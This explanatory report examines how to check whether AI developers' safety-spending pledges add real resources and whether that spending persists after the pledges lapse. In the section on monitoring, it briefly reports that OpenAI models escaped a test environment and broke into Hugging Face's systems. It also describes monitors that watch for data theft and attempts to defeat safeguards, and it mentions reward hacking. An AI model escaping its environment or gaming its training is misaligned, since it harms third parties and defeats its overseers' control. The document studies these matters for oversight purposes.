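# How to verify that AI developers' safety spending lasts after a commitment ends

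## What developers have promised to spend on safety, and how such promises end

AI developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train large AI models and sell access to them. They divide their research and development (R&D) between making models more capable and safety work, a loose category that includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave as intended, monitoring them while they run and protecting them from theft. Figures for the split are rare. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute (computing power) from 13 to 20 July 2026.

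Since 2023, several developers and at least one of their suppliers have publicly made safety-spending commitments, which are promises to devote a stated amount of money, compute or staff to safety. These commitments usually run for a limited time, and nobody has settled how an outsider would check them. Checking is difficult because a company can keep its promise without giving safety work more resources than it would have had anyway. The company may have already planned to spend the money, or it may have taken the money from safety teams that the promise did not mention. Even where the extra spending is real, it can gradually disappear after the lapse, when the commitment stops binding.

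### The terms a commitment needs

Checking a commitment requires a written record of the unit, the amount or share, the covered activities, the baseline and the period.

Developers count their safety spending in dollars, compute, credit for their own products, or people. In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and that more than 100 further moves were under way (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). This headcount is fairly concrete, but it has no end date, and "related work" leaves open which activities count. In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026), but this was an announced change of direction rather than a dated pledge. Both moves may matter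 a great deal for safety, but neither is a commitment that anyone could later judge kept or broken.

In an industry that grows this fast, a fixed amount promised for safety can soon become a much smaller share of a company's budget. If a company promises $100 million a year and its R&D budget triples, the promise falls to a third of its original share of that budget. Promising a share avoids this problem, but the size of the promise then depends on what it is a share of. Ten per cent of R&D compute is much less than ten per cent of all compute, since the total also includes the machines that serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra safety compute has to come from one of the other two. Safety research is a single block in that model, but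 in a real company it consists of many teams. If a pledge covers only some of them, the company can also meet it by taking compute from the rest.

Covered activities are the kinds of work that count towards the promise. The period is how long it binds. The baseline is an estimate of what the developer would have spent without the commitment. It is the least familiar of the five terms and probably the most important. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommended a similar comparison in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on promises given to the US government from 2023 onwards. They proposed that signatories of future commitments publish a report, for example after six months, to clarify whether they had changed their actions relative to what they would have done anyway.

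### Four pledges against the five terms

The oldest pledge with a clear sum attached is the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), a joint announcement with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, put the initial funding at over $10 million to support independent researchers. The main focus was new ways of evaluating models and of red teaming them, which means probing them systematically for harmful capabilities. The announcement gave only a combined total for the four companies and four philanthropic partners, so readers cannot work out what any single developer owed. One of the partners, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, had not yet formally committed its money. The companies also described the fund as an important part of fulfilling an earlier promise to the White House to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities, so someone adding up the industry's commitments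 could easily count the same money twice.

The chipmaker Nvidia was more exact about time. In October 2026 it announced a donation of compute to British researchers worth $50 million a year for five years, and CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* gives the same terms. The compute is for research on the safety and security of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. Nvidia will pay for access through British cloud companies, but when it announced the donation it had not yet settled the providers or the commercial terms, which will determine how many hours of computing $50 million buys. It also listed the donation's value, timing and delivery among its forward-looking statements, which it accepts no obligation to update unless the law requires it.

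The largest pledge may not be safety spending. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and similar bodies defend themselves against cyber attacks. Daybreak is OpenAI's restricted service for vetted defenders, who use its models to find and repair weaknesses in software. OpenAI describes the billion on the same page both as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships, and as $1 billion of subsidised access alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. A dollar of credit may cost OpenAI much less than a dollar to supply, and the company has not explained how it values the credit.

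The table compares these three with OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use a fifth of its compute for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The last column counts the terms each pledge includes, even loosely worded ones, so the scores are generous.

| Pledge | Unit | Amount or share | Covered activities | Baseline | Period | Terms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, October 2023 | Dollars | Over $10 million, no split by donor | Independent research, mainly evaluations and red teaming | None | None | 3 of 5 |
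| Nvidia, October 2026 | Compute, valued in dollars | $50 million a year | UK research on agent safety and security | None | Five years | 4 of 5 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak, September 2026 | Credit and support, valued in dollars | $1 billion | Cyber defence of essential services | None | Six months, as a target | 4 of 5 |
| OpenAI, compute pledge, July 2023 | Compute | 20% of the compute secured by then | Research on controlling superhuman AI | None | Four years | 4 of 5 |

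The baseline column is empty in every row. OpenAI comes closest to providing a baseline, because it mentions an earlier offer of up to $1 million in free credits and assistance after attacks on American water systems. But past spending is only a starting point, since a baseline should estimate what the company would have spent without the new commitment. OpenAI was already running Daybreak for defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, and it might well have subsidised more of them over the following six months without announcing a billion-dollar programme. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether it would have.

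Outsiders have proposed much larger commitments, relative to a developer's research, than any of these. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, argues that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety, which is about five and a half times Anthropic's 6%. The comparison is rough, because a budget includes salaries as well as compute, and because the 6% is one company's estimate of its own work in a single week. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), a minor forum post by ptd, suggests committing a quarter of compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of how capable models are. The post puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 169. Because this commitment would start at a capability level rather than on a set date, nobody can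 know in advance which year to use as the "before" in a comparison.

One worry about fixing a share years ahead is that nobody yet knows what safety research will need. Among the constant-share rules Gan modelled, committing before the safety technology is known does little harm unless safety work also advances capability. The model is simplified and its parameters are assumed, and the exception is a large one because some safety work does make products better.

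### How a commitment lapses

Commitments lapse in four ways, which leave a checker in rather different positions.

*Expiry* is the simplest way for a commitment to end. The period runs out, as Nvidia's will after five years. Everyone knows the date in advance, so an auditor can plan to measure spending before and after it. The company can also plan around the date, and may bring purchases forward into the period or delay cuts until just after it.

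*Fulfilment* means that the company has delivered what it promised. The AI Safety Fund has no end date, but a promise of $10 million is complete once the donors have paid in $10 million. The company controls the timing by choosing how fast to spend. Daybreak could end through fulfilment, if defenders use up the credit within six months, or the six months could pass with credit left over. OpenAI called the six months a target, so it is unclear what would happen to the remaining credit.

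*Withdrawal* happens when the company takes back the promise before it was due to end. The company may give no warning, so a checker who has not already collected spending figures will have no baseline for comparison.

*Replacement* happens when a new rule or promise takes over from an old one. If the new one defines safety work differently, or counts compute where the old one counted dollars, the figures from before and after the change can't be compared directly, and a cut can go unnoticed.

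The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 were meant to last until regulation replaced them. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* presents them as a step towards a legal regime for generative AI, and Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes the intention that they remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." The commitments dealt mostly with conduct, such as testing models before release and reporting on their limits. The companies also promised in general terms to advance AI safety research, but they named no amount, so there was no spending figure to check.

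Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments, even though the Biden administration's executive order on AI was later revoked. But it is unclear how anyone would know when the commitments had ended, because that wording does not specify whose regulations count, how much overlap is "substantial", or who decides. California, New York and the European Union have all legislated on frontier AI since the commitments were made. One signatory could reasonably hold that those laws have released it, while another considers itself bound until Congress acts. This ambiguity would be a serious defect in a spending commitment, because nobody can check whether spending was cut after a commitment ended without knowing when it ended.

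Developers can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in a well-documented case that did not concern spending. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version more favourably, as an effort to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

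Both descriptions can be accurate. Version 3.0 was a routine replacement of the policy document. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after version 3.0. But version 3.0 also withdrew the individual promise. Somebody who asked only whether Anthropic still had a Responsible Scaling Policy would have missed this, because the company had one throughout. A spending pledge inside a policy that a company revises every few months could disappear the same way, so a checker has to follow the promise itself from version to version.

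The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, asked seven outside reviewers to grade the main developers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers share many of the institute's concerns, and deciding whether a commitment has been weakened, rather than eliminated, is a matter of judgement.

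A developer can continue a safety practice after dropping its pledge to do so. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), Mynavi News reported. No pledge to pause required the delay. Likewise, a safety budget may survive after the pledge that created it lapses, or shrink while the pledge is still formally in force.

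### Names for what can happen to the money

*Covered spending* is spending that counts towards the commitment. All other safety spending is *uncovered*. The wording of the pledge determines which spending is covered, and this may not match any natural division in the work. For instance, if a developer pledges money only for red teaming, its spending on research into how models work internally is uncovered.

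*Additionality* is the amount by which the commitment raises total safety spending above the baseline. Covered spending can rise steeply while the total barely moves, in which case a company that reports only the covered figure will seem to have achieved more than it has. If a new law or a frightening incident would have raised the budget by the same amount, the commitment added nothing.

*Displacement* is a fall in uncovered safety spending caused by a rise in covered spending. For example, if a company meets its pledge by moving ten researchers from studying the inside of models to red teaming, its total safety staff doesn't grow. The term also includes moving resources from covered work to other safety work. This would typically happen after the commitment lapses, when the company no longer has a reason to favour the covered work. Someone who checked only covered spending would then mistake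 the transfer for a cut in safety spending.

*Relabelling* is different because no work changes. The company starts counting something it already does, such as filtering spam or fixing crashes, as safety work, so its reported safety spending rises. The two can look identical in a published total. Telling them apart requires records of what people and machines were doing, not only of how the company categorized the work.

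*Reversal* is a fall in safety spending after the lapse that undoes some or all of the additional spending. It can happen even when the dollar amount holds steady, because if a company's R&D spending doubles while its safety spending stays level, safety's share of R&D halves. This is one reason to measure persistence as a share of R&D. Some decline can also be part of a sensible plan rather than a sign of bad faith. In Gan's baseline case, when extra safety compute comes out of what customers would have used, the developer does best to concentrate it early.

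The *persistence ratio* is the additional safety spending after a commitment lapses divided by the additional spending during it, both as shares of R&D. If a pledge added 3% of R&D and 1.5% remains afterwards, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that all of the additional spending lasted, and 0 means that spending returned to the baseline. If the pledge never added anything, the ratio is undefined.

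### An example ledger

This example uses an invented company to show how these quantities interact. In year 0, the company spends $1 billion on R&D, including $40 million on the kinds of safety work that its pledge will cover and $60 million on other safety work. It then promises to spend 10% of its R&D budget on the covered work in years 1 to 3. The commitment expires at the end of year 3.

| | R&D | Covered safety spending | Uncovered safety spending |
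|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0, before the pledge | 1,000 | 40 | 60 |
| Year 3, last year of the pledge | 3,000 | 300 | 60 |
| Year 5, after the lapse | 5,000 | 300 | 225 |

The company kept its promise, since 300 is exactly 10% of 3,000. It could add that covered spending rose more than sevenfold and did not fall after the lapse. A critic could reply that other safety spending stayed flat for three years while R&D tripled, and that covered spending then stayed flat while R&D grew by another two thirds. The critic would still have to explain the rise in uncovered spending from 60 to 225, which might be new money, work moved back out of the covered category, or old work under a new heading.

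Even if every number in the ledger is correct, the pledge's effect remains unknown, because it depends on what the company would have spent on safety in years 3 and 5 if it had promised nothing.

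## What counts as safety spending

Somebody has to decide what belongs in the invented company's $300 million of covered safety spending before anyone can estimate what it would have spent without its pledge. The persistence ratio is meaningful only if the company counts safety spending the same way during the pledge and after it. If it counts its security team only during the pledge, it will appear to have cut safety work afterwards, while counting the team only after the pledge lapses can hide a real cut. Outsiders can conclude little from OpenAI's 2023 pledge because nobody settled the definition in advance.

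### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Kahn (2024) investigated what became of that promise in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article drawing on about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. One said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

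These readings differ in total compute as well as in timing. In the table, OpenAI's capacity is 100 units in July 2023 and triples every year. The percentages show the promised compute as a share of the company's capacity at the start of each year.

| Year starting | Total capacity | 20% each year | 5% a year | Mostly in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 2 (2%) |
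| July 2024 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| July 2025 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) |
| Promised over four years | | 80 | 20 | 20 |

Under the first reading, the team gets four times as much compute as under the other two. But its share of the company's compute still falls from a fifth to less than a hundredth, because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had in 2023, not of what it would have later. After *n* years in which the company's compute triples annually, the team's share is 20% / 3ⁿ.

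Tripling is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, but OpenAI's compute has grown fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier.

The word "secured" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs from cloud companies. "Secured" could cover chips that OpenAI owned, rented, or had ordered but would not receive for another year. Kahn paraphrases the promise as a fifth of the company's "then-available" resources, which would exclude chips on order. If OpenAI had large orders outstanding in July 2023, a fifth of its "secured" compute could have been much more than a fifth of its available compute.

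In practice, according to Kahn's sources, the team received its compute through the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request "flex" compute, or extra chip time for new projects, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the team, voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. In May 2024, Sutskever and his co-lead, Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

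Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But the sources all agreed that Leike's team never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 total, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

That is good evidence that OpenAI was failing to deliver 20% a year, but weaker evidence that it had broken its promise, because under the other readings it had to provide much less in the first year. The New Yorker later reported a figure of 1% to 2%. This would be too little if OpenAI had promised 5% a year, but enough for the first three years under the back-loaded reading. A generous reader could therefore argue that OpenAI had not broken its promise by May 2024, even as it disbanded the team the compute was meant for.

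The four years run to July 2027. If capacity had tripled every year, OpenAI could deliver all 20 units of the smaller total in the final year, using about 0.7% of that year's capacity. It may already use more than that on alignment research, but it is unclear whether such work would count, because the promise was for research on controlling superhuman systems. After the team ended, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work for future ones.

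A checker could resolve most of this by adding up sixteen quarterly compute allocations, provided that OpenAI first stated how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and which projects counted. It would have been far easier to write both down at the start, before the company knew which definitions would favour it.

### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026 is based on a better-defined quantity. The company published it on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how much of its research is done by AI and how closely it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor these metrics.

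Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety. Sorting work into safety and capability takes considerable judgement, since one experiment can serve both. Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called its figures conservative for that reason.

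Counting a project as safety work only if it leans towards safety gives a conservative figure for the week measured, but the rule is much less reliable for comparing two periods. Suppose that out of 100 units of R&D compute, 6 go to work that is purely for safety and another 10 go to projects that serve safety and capabilities equally. The reported share is 6%. If the company later cancels all the mixed projects and gives their compute to capability research, the reported share is still 6%. If it instead decides that those projects lean slightly towards safety, the share rises to 16%, even though the researchers are doing the same work.

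Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule that would count any compute with a positive effect on capabilities as capability compute, even if the work also made models safer. They want to verify that companies have slowed down, so they would rather overcount capability research than undercount it. The rule makes it harder to pass off product work as safety, but it would also exclude a lot of useful safety research. They concede that they cannot give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases.

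The share of compute a company reports as safety spending can depend as much on the total it is measured against as on the rule for what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an imaginary company that uses 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D, 4% on other R&D, 4% on classifiers that check for misuse, and 19% on serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, and 7% is idle. If all of the other R&D is safety research, it makes up 4% of the company's total compute but 5.9% of its R&D compute. Counting the classifiers as safety raises the share of total compute from 4% to 8%, and leaving idle chips out of the total then raises it to 8.6%. A company could honestly publish any of these numbers, and if it switched from the lowest to the highest between two reports, it would appear to have more than doubled its safety effort.

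Anthropic published a second percentage for the same week, about 12%, and news organisations disagree about what it measures. Soni, Infobae, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe it as the safety share of the compute used for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI systems carry out themselves. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of R&D compute. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6% to 12% for "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

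The first description is very probably right, because four accounts agree on it and Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both ends are shares devoted to safety. "Monitoring" seems to be used loosely for safety work in general, since most of Infobae's examples are research.

On this reading, AI-driven research can't have used more than about half of Anthropic's R&D compute, because 12% of anything larger would exceed 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, the safety share of the remaining three quarters was 4%. Both 12% and 6% can therefore describe the same company in the same week, and a checker who compared this year's 12% with next year's 6% might wrongly report that the safety share had halved.

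A single week may also be unrepresentative, because training runs are large and irregular. Suppose safety jobs use 6 units of compute in a normal week and all other R&D uses 94. In a week when a big training run adds 50 units, the safety share falls to 4%. In a week when half the other work stops, it rises to about 11%. Something like the second case happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the company's latest models intended for release. If OpenAI had sampled one of those weeks, its safety share would probably have looked unusually high, even if its safety teams had received no extra compute.

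Dean and Larsen suggest that companies disclose their compute allocation every two weeks, with each disclosure covering the whole period. This would remove the problem of choosing a week, and readers could average over a year. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit measurement error to about 6%, even if a company was trying hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough for checking a slowdown, since capabilities R&D takes up most of the compute in their example. But if they mean six percentage points of total compute, the error would be larger than the entire 4% that their imaginary company devotes to other R&D, and the method would be too imprecise to show whether safety spending had survived.

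### Is monitoring safety work or a running cost?

In its post on the pause, OpenAI estimated that a new system for monitoring its models requires roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running trained models, as opposed to training them) that it monitors. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the company's 2023 pledge. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the overhead applies only to the work the system covers, and that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for it.

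Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. For the more capable Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

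Whether monitoring counts as safety spending makes a large difference to the total. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on R&D, including 30 on inference of the kind that OpenAI monitors. If monitoring takes 20% as much compute as that inference, it uses 6 more units. That is as much as all the safety work in Anthropic's sample week would use if Anthropic's R&D compute were also 100 units.

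There is a reasonable case for counting monitoring as safety spending, because it is meant to catch attacks by a developer's own models. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. But a developer whose agents can attack other people's computers needs some such system to run them at all. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for that research, and spending on it rises and falls with the amount of research. If the developer in the example doubles its monitored inference to 60 units, monitoring takes 12 units, even though nobody has decided to do more safety research.

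This second argument seems stronger for checking a pledge. If a company must spend money to run its own agents, it would probably have spent that money without a pledge. The spending would also continue after the pledge lapsed for as long as the agents kept running, so the company could report a high persistence ratio while cutting its alignment teams. The opposite error is also possible. If engineers find a way to do the same monitoring for 10% instead of 20%, measured spending halves while protection stays the same, and a careless checker would record a reversal.

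The sensible solution is to report monitoring on its own line. Dean and Larsen propose something close to this. Their logs would list monitoring as a separate type of workload and link each monitoring entry to the workloads it covers, so a reader could include monitoring in the safety total or leave it out. Business Today reports that Anthropic uses a monitor to check every action of about 30,000 research and engineering agents, but it is unclear whether the 6% includes that monitor's compute.

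Some of what safety costs a developer would not appear as safety spending. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Delaying a training run may cost a company more than any other safety measure that year, but the delay uses no money, chips or people for safety work. Any chips left idle during the delay should be counted as idle compute. A pledge of resources is the wrong way to account for this kind of cost. If asked why its safety spending fell, a company should not be able to answer with an estimate of what its delays cost.

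### Relabelling, and how tax researchers caught it

Each of these boundaries lets a company relabel existing work as safety work. In the same post, OpenAI listed some of its alignment techniques, including better reward models (the models that score another model's behaviour during training) and training that stops a model from earning high scores without doing its task. This work makes models safer and presumably makes them better products too, so a manager under pressure to reach a target could classify it as safety in good faith. Dean and Larsen likewise warn that a company with a target to meet can misclassify work without explicit deception.

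Relabelling can distort a comparison over time. Suppose the invented company from the ledger spent $30 million in year 0 on fixing crashes, which it did not call safety work. By year 3 this spending has grown to $90 million, in line with the rest of R&D, and the company now includes it in the $300 million that meets its pledge. The table gives covered spending in millions of dollars, with its share of R&D in brackets.

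| | As published | Crash fixing excluded from both years | Crash fixing included in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) | 70 (7%) |
| Year 3 | 300 (10%) | 210 (7%) | 300 (10%) |
| Rise in share of R&D | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |

Half of the published rise comes from the change of definition. Applied consistently, either definition gives a rise of 3 points. Whether crash fixing counts as safety work therefore hardly affects the measured rise, but it does affect whether the company kept its promise, since the company reached 7% on the original definition, not 10%. If the company stops counting crash fixing once the pledge expires, its reported safety spending will drop even though its engineers do the same work as before.

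The best evidence on how much relabelling to expect comes from Chinese corporate tax. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) studies a programme that cut a firm's income tax rate from 25% to 15% if, among other conditions, its R&D reached a set share of its sales. After a 2008 reform, the threshold was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. A firm that just missed its threshold did not get the lower rate, so firms had a strong reason to report a figure slightly above it.

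Unusually many firms reported R&D just above the threshold for their size group, and unusually few reported R&D just below it. This pattern appeared in all three size groups, each at a different threshold, which is hard to explain by anything other than the tax rule.

Bunching alone can't separate relabelling from real research, because a firm may have spent a little more on R&D to qualify. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at firms' other administrative expenses, since Chinese accounts recorded R&D in the same category and a firm could easily reclassify ordinary overheads as R&D. These other expenses fell at the same threshold, which they would have had no reason to do if firms had only added new research. Using a model fitted to the tax data, Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D.

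Roughly three quarters of the Chinese firms' reported R&D was genuine, which is evidence against assuming that a company with a spending target only relabels other expenses. The estimate shouldn't be applied directly to AI developers, because they have less incentive to relabel and also face less scrutiny. The Chinese firms stood to gain a large tax cut and had to satisfy tax officials, whereas an AI developer that misses a voluntary target mainly risks embarrassment.

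The bunching test needs a large number of firms, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. If one promises 10% and reports 10.1%, that might be careful planning. The second test can still be used, because it only requires checking whether spending in a neighbouring category fell when spending in the covered one rose. For an AI developer, the neighbouring categories would be product reliability, information security, spam and abuse prevention, and the filtering of training data. A checker would need figures for those categories from before the pledge, including the ones the company doesn't regard as safety work.

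Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe a random sample of non-capability projects, for example 30, drawn in proportion to the compute they use. Suppose that a company had relabelled a quarter of that compute, about the Chinese proportion, and that a competent reader could recognise a relabelled project from its description. The chance that none of the 30 draws would be a relabelled project is 0.75 to the power 30, or roughly 1 in 5,600. If the company had relabelled only 5%, the chance would be about one in five. Describing a random sample therefore takes little effort and can catch large-scale relabelling, but it is much less useful for detecting small amounts.

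### Compute, money, staff or time

After deciding which activities count, a checker has to choose a unit to measure them in. The examples so far have mostly used compute, which machines can log automatically. Because chips differ, Dean and Larsen would convert time on every chip into hours on one standard type and publish the conversion ratios. Without this conversion, a company could replace a safety team's new chips with the same number of old ones and report no change.

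A larger weakness of compute as a measure is that research doesn't always need much of it. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research relies more heavily on human expertise. Infobae adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models. Anthropic's 6% compute figure therefore doesn't mean that 6% of its research effort went to safety, and the share of its staff or budget could be quite different. The figure is more useful for measuring how Anthropic's safety spending changes over a year than for judging whether it spends enough.

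Measuring safety spending in money puts salaries, chips and outside grants on one scale, but the same sum buys more or less as prices change. If competition doubles what researchers earn, a company can double its spending on safety salaries without hiring anyone. If the price of computing halves, it can run the same experiments for half the money. A company that pays in credit for its own products, as with OpenAI's Daybreak programme, can also choose the price at which it values them.

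Staff numbers are harder to inflate with prices, and a former employee can often say whether they are roughly right. But a headcount doesn't show what resources the staff have. The Superalignment team still had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, and it had published research on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. Judged by staff alone, the effort might have seemed healthy for most of its short life, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

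Counting researchers' hours instead of their job titles accounts for people who split their week between safety and product work. It also exposes reorganisations that add "safety" to a team's name without changing its work. But somebody has to record the hours, and people who estimate them from memory at the end of a quarter can easily skew them towards a target.

| Unit | What it records well | What it misses |
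|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large experiments and research by AI agents | Work that depends on human expertise; differences between chips, unless converted |
| Money | Salaries, chips and grants together | Changes in pay and computing prices; the real cost of credit |
| Staff | The size of safety teams | Divided roles; whether the team has enough compute |
| Researcher time | People who work on safety part of the time | Research that AI agents do; badly kept records |

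Automation is changing which of these units is most useful. Anthropic reports that its model Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI R&D, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. According to Mint, the figure was below 1% in February 2026. As agents do more of the work, staff numbers and hours measure less of it and compute measures more. A pledge that spanned this change would be harder to verify. Suppose a company promises to employ 50 safety researchers for three years, and by the end agents can do half of their work. After the pledge lapses, the company could let 25 people go without doing less safety research, or keep all 50 while the rest of its research, with far more agents, grew tenfold.

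A commitment should set its binding requirement in one unit and require the developer to report figures in at least one other. Compute and researcher time are probably the best pair, because each can reveal cuts that the other misses. For example, a safety team's compute could hold steady after the commitment ends while its researchers start working on products for half the week, and compute figures alone would not show the change.

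## Additionality: whether the money would have been spent anyway

Additionality is actual safety spending minus the baseline, which is what the company would have spent without the commitment. A checker can find actual spending in the company's accounts but has to estimate the baseline. The usual starting points are last year's safety spending, safety's share of last year's budget, the company's earlier plans, and the spending of similar companies. These can give very different estimates for the same company.

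### Last year's amount and last year's share

The simplest baseline is the company's spending in the year before its pledge. The invented company in the ledger spent $40 million on covered safety work in year 0 and $300 million in year 3, so under this baseline $260 million of the year 3 spending counts as additional. But the company's R&D budget tripled over the same period, and it would probably have hired some more safety researchers even without the pledge. Their cost is included in the $260 million.

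Using last year's share of R&D as the baseline allows for growth in the company's budget. Covered work took 4% of R&D in year 0, and 4% of this year's $3,000 million is $120 million, so $180 million of the $300 million spent on covered work looks additional. That estimate may be too high, since the company's uncovered safety work did not grow.

Real research budgets have grown even faster than the one in the ledger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company's compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. The estimate is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

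Suppose a company with those totals had promised to spend a fixed $72 million per half-year on safety, which is 6% of the first total. A year later, that sum would be 1.2% of its research compute, and the company would have to spend about $356 million to keep safety at 6%. Anthropic made no such promise, and the $72 million does not come from its accounts.

A baseline of $72 million would also be very easy to exceed. If the same company let safety fall to 2% of the later total, it would still spend about $119 million on safety. It could then report $47 million of additional spending, even though it had cut safety's share by two thirds.

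The share baseline assumes that, without the pledge, safety work would have grown at the same rate as the rest of R&D. If a few very large training runs account for most of the growth in R&D, safety work might have grown more slowly, in which case the pledge added more than $180 million.

A company that knows a pledge is coming can lower either baseline by postponing safety work. Suppose the ledger company puts off $10 million of safety experiments in year 0 and spends the money on other research. Its year-0 share falls to 3%, the year-3 baseline falls from $120 million to $90 million, and the apparent effect of the pledge rises to $210 million. The $10 million delay creates $30 million of false additionality in year 3 alone, because R&D tripled. Averaging over several years before the pledge makes this harder, since the company would have to hold back safety work for longer. The company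 could also lower its share by counting more activities as R&D in the base year.

### The company's own plans

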